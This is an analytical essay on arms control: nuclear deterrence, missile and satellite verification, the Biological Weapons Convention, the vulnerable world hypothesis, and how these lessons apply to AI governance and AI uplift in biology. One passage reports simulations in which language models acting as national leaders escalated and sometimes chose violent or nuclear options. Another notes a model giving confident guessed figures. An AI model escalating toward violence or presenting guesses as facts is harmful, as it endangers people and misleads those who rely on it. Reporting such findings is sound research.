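Submarines remove most of this danger. Suppose each side also keeps five submarines at sea with 16 missiles each, as many as the first American missile submarines carried. The same attack on the silos would now leave the victim with 84 missiles instead of 4. More warheads would not help the attacker, because it doesn't know where to send them. If it had an even chance of finding each submarine, independently of the others, it would find all five only once in 32 attempts, and any submarine it missed would still have 16 missiles.

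This gives the victim a secure second strike. When both sides have one, the result is mutual assured destruction, in which neither can win a nuclear war, so neither should start one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) dates this change in American policy to the early 1960s, when the United States had lost much of its lead.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Retaliation can't be the whole reason, because this restraint began before missile submarines existed. Dafoe also credits a taboo against using the weapons.

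Missile defences can undermine a second strike, because a system that would stop only a small share of a full surprise attack can stop nearly all the warheads that survive a first strike. Suppose the attacker in the silo example has 100 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of stopping a warhead. If its rival launched all 1,000 of its warheads in a surprise attack, the interceptors would stop about 80. But if the attacker strikes the silos first, its rival can fire back only about 40 warheads. The attacker can then aim two interceptors at each, and on average fewer than two warheads will get through.

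The obvious response to missile defences is to build more warheads, and putting several on each missile made that fairly cheap. A race to build defences would therefore have intensified the race to build missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to prevent this with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed in May 1972 alongside the first SALT limits on missiles. It banned nationwide defences and allowed each side only two sites, with up to 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Fujimoto and Benz see the treaty as one of several responses to the instability that multiple warheads and better defences had created. The United States withdrew from it in 2002.

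### What the 300th warhead is worth

Dafoe argues that the nuclear gradient flattens once a state can be sure of retaliating. In his view, a 300th warhead has little value, which is why China kept fewer than 300 for nearly six decades. He adds that decades of innovation have mostly failed to upset deterrence between the nuclear powers.

A simple model supports him, with one important qualification. Suppose each warhead has an independent 10 percent chance of surviving an attack, getting past any defences and hitting its target. The probability that at least one of N warheads does so is:

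P = 1 − 0.9^N

This gives a 65 percent chance of retaliating with 10 warheads, 96 percent with 30 and almost 100 percent with 100. If the rival gets better at finding launchers or intercepting warheads, and each warhead's chance of getting through falls to 1 percent, 30 warheads give only a 26 percent chance of retaliating. The state then needs about 300 to get back to 95 percent. The curve flattens in both cases, at a number of warheads that depends on the rival's technology. A state that wants to be sure of hitting many targets needs more warheads than these figures.

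The growth of the American and Soviet arsenals in the 1950s poses little problem for the argument because neither side could yet be sure of retaliating. But the arsenals kept growing long after both sides had missile submarines, and their combined total passed 60,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. Some of this growth came from military planners targeting the other side's weapons as well as its cities. Each new Soviet silo gave the United States a reason to want another warhead or two, so the gradient stayed steep for the goal of destroying weapons. Both sides may also have believed, as Jervis suggested, that a bigger arsenal would help in disputes even if it added nothing to their ability to retaliate.

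Rivalry between armed services shaped nuclear policy from early on. In 1949 American admirals told Congress that the air force's plan for an "atomic blitz" was immoral and could not win a war, and they proposed dropping atomic bombs from the navy's planes instead.

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia got rid of more than four fifths of their warheads and could still retaliate. That is good evidence that most of the warheads had added little to deterrence.

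China's recent buildup is harder to explain. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had at least 600 warheads in January 2025, twice the ceiling Dafoe described, and had been adding about 100 a year since 2023. The institute also counted around 350 new missile silos that were finished or nearly finished. An attacker aiming two warheads at each silo would need 700, almost half of the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed the United States.

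China may be restoring a second-strike capability that it thinks American sensors, accurate weapons and missile defences have weakened. In that case Dafoe's argument still holds, but the strategic value of extra warheads levels off at a higher number than he thought. China may also want a larger arsenal for status, or to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. Extra warheads would then have value beyond retaliation, which his argument leaves out. The size of the build-up is consistent with either explanation.

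New START's expiry in February 2026 is a weaker test. If extra warheads are worth little, the gradient is flat, and a treaty limiting them is easy to sign but no one has a strong reason to save it. Washington turned down Russia's offer to keep the limits because it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (Kommersant, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

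In November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that nuclear war cannot be won. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) notes that this repeated a vow Reagan and Gorbachev made in 1985. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control commitments. According to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026), China has long resisted formal talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Washington and Beijing both treat this difference in size as a serious obstacle, which it would not be if only a secure second strike mattered.

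### Comparing nuclear technology with AI

Zaidi and Dafoe listed seven ways AI differs from nuclear technology. Dafoe's handbook chapter condensed these into six points, leaving out the private sector's leading role in AI and the greater difficulty of preventing AI accidents.

| Point | How AI differs, according to Dafoe | Developments since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Dangerous uses are harder to separate from beneficial ones | Strengthen the point |
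| Value | Non-military benefits are much greater | Strengthen it |
| Diffusion | Many more people and countries have the technology | Weaken it for training the best models, but not for copying or using them |
| Discernibility of risks | The dangers are harder to understand | Weaken it somewhat |
| Verification and control | Developments are harder to check, and the supply chain is harder to control | Weaken it for large training runs, but not for finished models |
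| Strategic gradient | Further advances may keep adding strategic value | Make the nuclear gradient look less flat |

The contrast between AI and nuclear technology on dual use can be overdrawn. The failure of denaturing showed that no simple line divides civilian from military nuclear fuel, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) notes that civilian and military nuclear programmes share facilities. But nuclear material is physical, so inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty can measure it. With AI, the same models and hardware serve both purposes. Defence contractors have also formed partnerships with leading AI companies since 2021, so the overlap is now commercial as well as technical.

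Participants in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) emphasised that states funded and controlled early nuclear research, whereas private companies with commercial aims lead most AI research. A limit on AI would therefore cost companies and their customers a lot, while a limit on warheads costs the civilian economy almost nothing.

The United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's computing power for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), which compares this with the small number of states that could once enrich uranium on an industrial scale. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues instead that AI has no inputs that a government could deny to others. Dasdan more convincingly distinguishes between entering at the frontier, which is hard, and reproducing or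 deploying what others have built, which is easier. Uranium doesn't spread in this second way because a stockpile of it can't be copied.

The risks of AI are easier to see than they were in 2021. In simulations that Fujimoto and Benz describe, researchers asked five language models to act as national leaders. All five showed some escalation early on, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear options. Governments can also identify particular dangers. In November 2026, Russia, China and the United States were reportedly discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals (The Moscow Times, *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use*, 2026). But a simulation is much less persuasive than a destroyed city, and Zaidi and Dafoe think Hiroshima was part of the reason people took international control seriously.

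Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements for verification. During the Cold War, experts used neutron detectors to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no similar measurement can show whether an AI system will behave dangerously, because methods for examining the inside of a model do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Training a very large model is easier to detect, since it takes specialised chips and data centres.

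The sixth point depends partly on how much value further advances in AI would bring, and the race between AI companies is better evidence of that than the nuclear case. But AI's gradient is connected to that of nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a lead in AI will not necessarily let one state dominate another as long as nuclear deterrence holds. A lead could do so if AI undermined deterrence, and nuclear weapons would then have a steep gradient again. In the submarine example, an attacker whose AI could find each submarine 95 percent of the time would have a 77 percent chance of finding all five, up from 3 percent.

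The destructiveness of nuclear weapons led to restraint in their use, as the theory predicts when the victim can retaliate, but the superpowers still raced to build more. The prediction that states would stop building once they had a secure second strike failed for the superpowers during the Cold War. It held for China for decades, but China's expansion now puts it in doubt again.

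## Rockets and satellites: telling military from civilian uses

A secure second strike gave the superpowers a reason to limit their missiles, but each also had to know whether the other was keeping to the limits. In 1964 they discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The United States wanted to inspect both missile bases and civilian space-launch sites, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. In 1972 the two countries signed limits on missile launchers without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute much of this change to the fact that, by the early 1970s, observers could easily tell a military missile from a rocket for launching satellites.

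### What inspectors need to see, and what else they might learn

Distinguishability determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. If a civilian programme could hide a military one, inspectors have to go inside, because watching from a distance isn't enough. The harm that monitoring can do depends on integration.

Vaynman and Volpe use four features to judge how distinguishable a technology's military and civilian versions are: what they look like, whether their makers use the same equipment and methods, whether armed forces deploy them in recognisable ways, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. For example, a navy could once disguise a metal warship as a merchant ship, but only with changes that made it worse at fighting.

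They score integration separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy, based on how many uses the technology has and how cheaply people can adopt it. An inspector checking a drone factory for armed models could also learn how it makes unarmed ones, which would help a commercial competitor or an air force looking for targets. By contrast, an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

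| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Best prospects. States can spot violations easily, and inspections reveal few other secrets. Example: long-range missiles after 1970. | Modest prospects. States can spot violations but fear inspections, so they rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors see. Example: warships. |
| **Low distinguishability** | Modest prospects. States need intrusive inspections but can afford to accept them for a narrow set of activities. Example: nuclear fuel. | Worst prospects, the "dead zone". States need intrusive inspections and cannot afford to accept them. Example: satellites after 1970. |

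### How much monitoring is enough

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turned the transparency-security trade-off into a formal model. One state can try to arm in secret, and its rival watches for signs of this. The rival offers concessions in return for restraint and withdraws them if it detects cheating. A deal can hold only if the expected loss from being caught is at least as large as the expected gain from cheating. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the condition is:

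[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, G is what the cheater gains by succeeding instead of being caught, and k is the cost of trying. λ also appears on the left because the model assumes that everyone notices a successful attempt.

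Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, the rival must detect at least 39 percent of unfinished attempts. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the rival must detect at least 94 percent. A technology that lets a state arm quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

If spies and satellites can't detect that many attempts, the state can let inspectors in. But suppose inspections thorough enough to detect more than 60 percent of attempts would also reveal so many weaknesses that the rival would rather attack than keep the deal. If detecting 39 percent is enough, the two sides can choose any level of monitoring from 39 to 60 percent. If they need 94 percent, any monitoring reliable enough for one side would be too dangerous for the other.

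Without the trade-off, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could let its rival see everything. Distrust alone therefore can't explain why arms control fails. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, disputes the premise that governments act on the cheating they detect. It holds that Washington is usually reluctant to do so because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Better monitoring does little to deter cheating if governments overlook what they find.

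Iraq's dispute with weapons inspectors shows how severe the trade-off can be. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. American officials took Iraq's refusals as a sign that it had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse, and the two countries would have avoided the 2003 war. This slightly overstates the case, since Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended and might have refused inspections to protect that option.

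### Rockets

American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962. But the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and sites, so a photograph of a rocket on its pad did not show what the rocket was for.

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was moving its missiles into underground silos, and it later put some on mobile launchers. Space rockets grew larger to lift heavier loads, kept using liquid fuel and stayed at well-known sites. Analysts preparing a 1971 intelligence estimate could easily tell the two apart. During the talks that led to the SALT agreements, the United States stopped demanding inspections.

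Coe and Vaynman instead attribute the change to better spy satellites, which they argue made inspections unnecessary. The terms of the 1972 agreement support this view, because they counted launchers, which satellites could photograph, and not the missiles themselves. In the other paper, Vaynman and Volpe argue that the 1971 estimate attributed the improvement to diverging Soviet designs, not to better cameras. That is good evidence that the designs mattered, but it doesn't show that the limits would have been possible with the satellites of 1964.

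The military balance had changed too. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union well behind the United States, which gave Moscow a reason to refuse it with or without inspections. By 1972 the two arsenals were much closer. Vaynman and Volpe accept that this change made limits more attractive, but say it can't explain why the earlier talks got stuck on inspections. However, a government that dislikes a proposal for other reasons may use inspections as an excuse to reject it.

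Agreement can also become possible without any change in the weapon. Talks on intermediate-range missiles failed in 1983 and succeeded in 1987. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. It later designed a sensor that could identify banned missiles at the gate of a Soviet missile factory without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders decided that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence.

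Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* puts more weight on domestic politics. She argues that upheaval inside a rival state makes other governments less sure of its intentions. Governments that had expected the rival to cheat then have a reason to risk an agreement, provided it comes with strict monitoring. In late 1986 Soviet advisers were studying Reagan's declining popularity, and in September 1987 American officials were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate.

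### Satellites

Early satellites did only a few military and scientific jobs, and American analysts could usually tell them apart. In 1966 they judged that the Soviet Union would find it "extremely difficult" to hide bombs in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit but did not provide for verification, because American officials trusted US intelligence to detect a violation.

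Over the next decade, military and civilian spacecraft became much harder to tell apart. Both countries built space stations, and the United States was developing the Space Shuttle. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Satellites also became far more widely used. Armed forces needed them for navigation, surveillance and precision strikes, and by the 1980s businesses used them for shipping and surveying.

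President Carter proposed limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1977, and the United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks between June 1978 and June 1979. The Soviet delegates often asked to include the Space Shuttle among the banned weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to verify that the Shuttle was harmless. The Reagan administration rejected new Soviet proposals in 1981, citing verification problems, and told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian space systems. Another attempt in 1987-89 failed for similar reasons, even though the two countries were agreeing to detailed inspections of missiles at the time.

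Some scholars blame the lack of an agreement on anti-satellite weapons on the end of détente, the period of better relations between the superpowers in the 1970s. The first set of talks never resumed after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. But the last round had ended without agreement that June, three days before Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty on missiles on 18 June. Poor relations therefore can't be the whole explanation, although negotiators had spent years on SALT II and only one year on anti-satellite weapons. An analysis in War on the Rocks also finds that states have reached arms control agreements in both tense and calmer periods.

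A lack of shared interest is a stronger rival explanation. The US Office of Technology Assessment, in *ASAT Arms Control* (1985), noted that the Soviet Union had a working anti-satellite weapon, while the United States was developing a potentially better one but had not yet tested it. A permanent test ban might have left the United States behind for good. In a letter published by the Reagan Library (1984), Reagan listed three obstacles to limits: verification, the variety of threats to satellites, and the ability of Soviet satellites to find targets for Soviet forces. The third is a reason to want anti-satellite weapons even if a ban would be easy to verify.

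According to War on the Rocks, American officials had long been divided between keeping space safe for reconnaissance and being able to shoot down Soviet satellites. American and Soviet interests had been closer in 1967, the year of the Outer Space Treaty. *Antisatellite Warfare without Nuclear Risk*, from the University of Maryland research centre CISSM, notes that both superpowers understood the treaty to protect satellites that gave early warning or checked arms agreements. Besides stability, governments may want a treaty to give them an advantage over a rival, which Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, lists among the main purposes of negotiation. Soviet attempts to ban the Shuttle fit that description.

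The comparison between 1967 and the later talks is also weak because the proposed bans covered different things. The 1967 treaty did not restrict weapons that attack satellites from the ground. The United States signed it while operating such a weapon, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors kept on Johnston Island in the Pacific from 1964 to 1970. Nobody knows whether a ban on these weapons would have succeeded in 1967, when satellites were easier to tell apart.

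Some anti-satellite weapons also raised a problem of observability that had nothing to do with civilian spacecraft. Pike, who worked on space policy at the Federation of American Scientists, warned that a new American rocket launched from an F-15 fighter might be impossible to verify because it was so small. *Space weapons*, a 1984 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued, however, that the United States and the Soviet Union could quickly negotiate an effective ban based on a 1983 Soviet draft. But that draft would also have banned military uses of crewed spacecraft, including the Shuttle.

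The 1972 ABM Treaty banned space-based missile defences until the United States withdrew from it, although Vaynman and Volpe say that states have agreed on no limits on building weapons in space since 1967. The SALT agreements also prohibited each side from interfering with the satellites that the other used to check compliance. States therefore agreed on some limits after satellites had entered the dead zone, though not the broad ban they were discussing.

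Space technology is even more widely used now. SpaceX operates thousands of satellites, and Ukrainian soldiers use satellite internet to coordinate fire and fly drones, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025). Russia is reportedly experimenting with a nuclear-armed satellite. Putting one into orbit would break the 1967 treaty, so even an agreement from the easier period may not last.

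### Warships and reactors

Because warships are distinguishable but highly integrated, the theory predicts agreements that avoid intrusive inspections. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 fit this prediction. They limited the size and total tonnage of large warships and relied on spies and newspapers to reveal violations. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought that spies might miss a small excess in tonnage but would notice a large one.

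The same governments failed to limit their armies and air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to military ones, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so limits would have needed inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. One minister worried about showing the "bareness of the cupboard", because France might then doubt that Britain could defend it.

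Nuclear technology has the opposite properties. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but few other industries or military units depend on it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 therefore allows states to produce nuclear fuel as long as the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect the work. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but did not mention any danger to the country's wider defences. They also saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

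This is weaker evidence about rivals than it looks, because the treaty requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. The superpowers wrote much of it and pressed others to join, but did not have to open their own weapons plants to inspectors.

### What the 29 episodes show

Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or to carry one. They identified 24 and checked the list against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. Five technologies changed enough to count as two cases each, which gives 29 episodes. For each episode, they scored distinguishability and integration as high or low, then studied agreements and negotiating records for signs that problems with detection or disclosure had limited the options.

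| Distinguishability and integration | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Support for the theory, as Vaynman and Volpe rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, low | 2 | 2 | 2 strong |
| High, high | 16 | 16, three of them only imposed on defeated countries | 13 strong, 3 neutral |
| Low, low | 6 | 3 | 4 strong, 2 neutral |
| Low, high | 5 | 1, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification measures | 4 strong, 1 moderate |

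Distinguishability predicts agreement very well. States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where it was high and in only 4 of the 11 where it was low. Integration is a weaker predictor, because when observers could tell military from civilian uses, states reached agreements on widely used technologies as often as on niche ones. Integration mainly affects how states check compliance. After the 1953 Korean armistice, for example, inspectors could count incoming weapons only at designated ports of entry.

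Among technologies with low distinguishability, the apparent effect of integration depends on a disputable choice about how to classify chemical technology. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology both score low on distinguishability, low on military integration and high on civilian integration. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in the high-integration group and chemical technology in the low-integration group, because few military units used chemical weapons. If both were in the high-integration group, states would have reached agreements in two of five low-integration episodes and two of six high-integration ones, which is almost the same rate. The Chemical Weapons Convention, with its intrusive inspections, would also become a clear exception to the dead zone.

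The boundaries between episodes also matter. Vaynman and Volpe treat fixed-wing aircraft from 1903 to 2020 as a single episode with high distinguishability and successful agreements. But Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure to limit air forces between the wars to the difficulty of telling military from civilian aviation. On their account, a separate episode for those years would show low distinguishability and a failure to agree on limits.

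The predictions of "modest prospects" are also hard to prove wrong. The prediction is only that detection will be a serious problem that states can sometimes overcome, so Vaynman and Volpe count both the failed missile freeze of 1964 and the successful inspections of nuclear plants as strong support for it. They published their scoring rules and case studies, so other researchers can challenge particular scores, but they developed the theory, scored the technologies and judged whether the outcomes fitted themselves.

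### Can the theory say anything about AI?

The study leaves out components such as microprocessors, enabling technologies such as electricity, support systems such as communications, and manufacturing methods. Vaynman and Volpe had good reason to exclude them, because including them would have seemed to confirm the dead zone. Most of these technologies are widely used and have no clear line between military and civilian uses, and no treaty limits them, but states have little to gain from limiting electricity anyway.

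General AI has more in common with electricity or microprocessors than with missiles, and Vaynman and Volpe call it an enabling technology. Applying their findings to it is therefore an extrapolation. They nevertheless conclude that attempts to control AI "will face insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones from the outside, so inspectors would need access to their inner workings. They also expect AI to be so widely used that states would refuse this access for fear of revealing other military and commercial secrets.

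One suggested alternative is to limit what states do with AI instead of what they build. Other states could then look for the effects of an action without inspecting the system behind it, but they could respond only after the damage was done.

Coe and Vaynman also mention that the powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have avoided having to tell military motor vehicles from civilian ones by banning both, though at enormous cost to their economies. A limit on all very large AI systems, whatever their purpose, would have the same advantage and a similar drawback, but it could be more practical if it covered only a few developers and the chips they use.

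The theory predicts that states can limit weapons that are easy to tell from civilian technology but will struggle when the two look alike and are widely used. The 29 episodes broadly fit this prediction, especially on distinguishability. But in the histories of rockets and satellites, it is impossible to separate the effect of distinguishability from the effects of better surveillance, changes in the military balance and governments' wish to keep their own weapons.

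## Biological weapons: destructive, easy to hide and hard to verify

In Vaynman and Volpe's theory, biological weapons have the worst prospects for arms control, because the same laboratories can be used for medicine and for weapons, and they exist almost everywhere. Yet in 1972 states agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention, which was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction, even though it did not provide for inspections.

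### A ban that nobody could check

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not ask the Soviet Union to do the same first. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, had argued that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from biological ones, and would lose a lot if its research made them cheap enough for weaker states to copy. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled that the president likewise relied on nuclear weapons, saying the United States would use them against anyone who attacked it with germs.

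The Convention forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Legality therefore depends on purpose, which can't be observed directly. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its own programme soon after signing. Biopreparat, officially a civilian maker of medicines, ran many of the laboratories, and the programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 an accidental release from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and American experts argued for years about whether to believe them. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its laboratory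 directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

The American renunciation was just as hard to confirm. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist, wrote in his memoir that he had believed the United States had a secret programme too, until he toured its abandoned sites in December 1991.

From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations to the Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the measures would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets without catching cheats. Six weeks later, the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had indeed kept several biodefence projects secret. In their 2026 threat assessment, cited in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, the US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably still have offensive biological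 and chemical programmes.

### Low usefulness or moral taboo?

One explanation for the restraint is that the weapons were of little use, because they act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side. The other is that people find spreading disease so repugnant that governments hesitate to do it, whatever the military advantage.

Chemical weapons provide a partial test of these explanations. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of both chemical and biological weapons in war, and both disgusted the public. If disgust had driven Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons, he should have given up chemical weapons too. But he kept the chemical stockpile, which the armed forces wanted for retaliation in kind, and the United States did not agree to destroy it until the 1990s. This favours the first explanation, at least for the United States.

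This explanation works less well for the Soviet Union, which also had nuclear weapons and still spent heavily on biological ones. American trials at sea in the 1960s had also suggested that biological weapons could affect very large areas. The taboo better explains why the Soviet Union lied. It could have withdrawn from the Convention on three months' notice, but it hid its programme instead, even though a secret weapon can't deter anyone. But the taboo did not stop the programme, and it had not stopped Japan from using biological weapons in China during the Second World War.

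The weapons' low usefulness probably explains most of the American decision, while the taboo made the consequences worse for anyone seen breaking the ban. Neither would restrain someone who finds the weapons useful and doesn't care about disgrace.

### Who gains from destruction

Biological weapons are strongly destruction-biased, meaning they can destroy value but are poor at capturing it. Governments usually go to war for something they can keep, such as territory, factories or a compliant neighbour. An epidemic damages all of these and may spread back to the attacker's own country. A state can still threaten to use such a weapon, but its victim can retaliate against its capital and army.

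A small group may have nothing to retaliate against, and a few groups want destruction for its own sake. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a belief in a coming apocalypse. Its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s failed, and it then turned to chemical weapons, killing 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In 2001 someone posted letters containing a biological agent to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who had rare expertise that Aum Shinrikyo lacked, but he died before any trial.

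The number of possible attackers matters as much as their motives. Suppose that 10 governments could carry out a biological attack, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, and that 10,000 people outside government could too, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000. The expected number of attacks per year is 0.01 from governments and 0.1 from everyone else. A perfect treaty between the governments would cut the total by only 9 percent. If new technology then raised the number of capable people to 100,000, the chance of at least one attack by them in a year would be:

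1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63 percent

These numbers are invented, and a state's attack and an amateur's are counted as equal, though the state's would probably be far larger. But the example shows why a danger can grow even if nobody becomes more malicious.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the extreme case of this reasoning in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

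Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably prevent individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, and states can't reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

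Bostrom's main thought experiment is "easy nukes". Nuclear bombs turned out to need rare materials and a large industry, but physicists in the early 1930s could not have known this. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from a few everyday materials. Governments could not have kept the discovery secret for long or removed such ordinary materials from the economy. Even if only a tiny share of people had wanted to destroy a city, cities would have kept being destroyed. A secure second strike protects states from each other, but it would not have prevented these attacks.

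Bostrom considers four kinds of response: restricting or redirecting technological development, changing people's motives, policing that can stop almost any attack in advance, and much stronger global governance. Policing matters most against easy nukes. His extreme example is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when it raises an alarm. He does not recommend building this now, but argues that the hypothesis, if true, gives a reason for such measures, though other reasons may outweigh it.

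The most serious objection is that the solution could also be catastrophic. A government that watches everyone could become impossible to remove, and it might decide that its critics are the danger. Bostrom accepts that better surveillance and stronger global governance could each make a lasting tyranny more likely.

The hypothesis also specifies neither a date nor a technology, so no amount of safe experience can refute it. A government needs evidence about biology, not just the hypothesis, to decide whether biology in the 2020s calls for tighter laboratory rules or for something close to the panopticon.

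Others object that people invent protective technologies as well as dangerous ones. Bostrom agrees, and wants societies to develop the protective ones faster and the dangerous ones more slowly, but in biology the same research often leads to both.

A final objection is that people who want to kill at random are rare and mostly incompetent, as Aum Shinrikyo's failure suggests. But AI might supply some of the skill they lack, and their incompetence would then protect the public less.

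### Does AI help novices or experts?

The largest public laboratory trial found that AI helped novices little. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 people with minimal laboratory experience to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the models' safety filters. Another 76 such people were assigned to use only the internet. Both groups worked for eight weeks, without teachers, on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks.

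So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its margin of error includes both a large drop in success and an increase of about 2.6 times. The AI group did get further, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, which estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

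Many readers took the result to mean that hands-on skill is the main barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, cast doubt on this after reviewing the AI group's conversations and notebooks. In one task, participants had to work out on a computer which materials to combine before any hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people who requested the right materials, of whom 12 (21 percent) succeeded. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used them, often after bad advice from the AI. Only 29 tried a combination and a procedure that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 percent, although those 29 may have been the most careful people in the group. The models of 2026 no longer make several of the AI's mistakes, so the trial probably understates how much current AI can help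 a novice.

AI already gave novices large gains in 2025 on biology work done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with a technical background worked either only with it or only without it. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices did not get the most out of them. About 90 percent of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

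People with some training may gain more from AI than either beginners or top specialists. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that users with basic university training can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Anthropic's 2026 tests of its model Claude Mythos 5.1 suggest the same. The model made confident mistakes, including guessed figures, and users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of them. Biology experts gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist.

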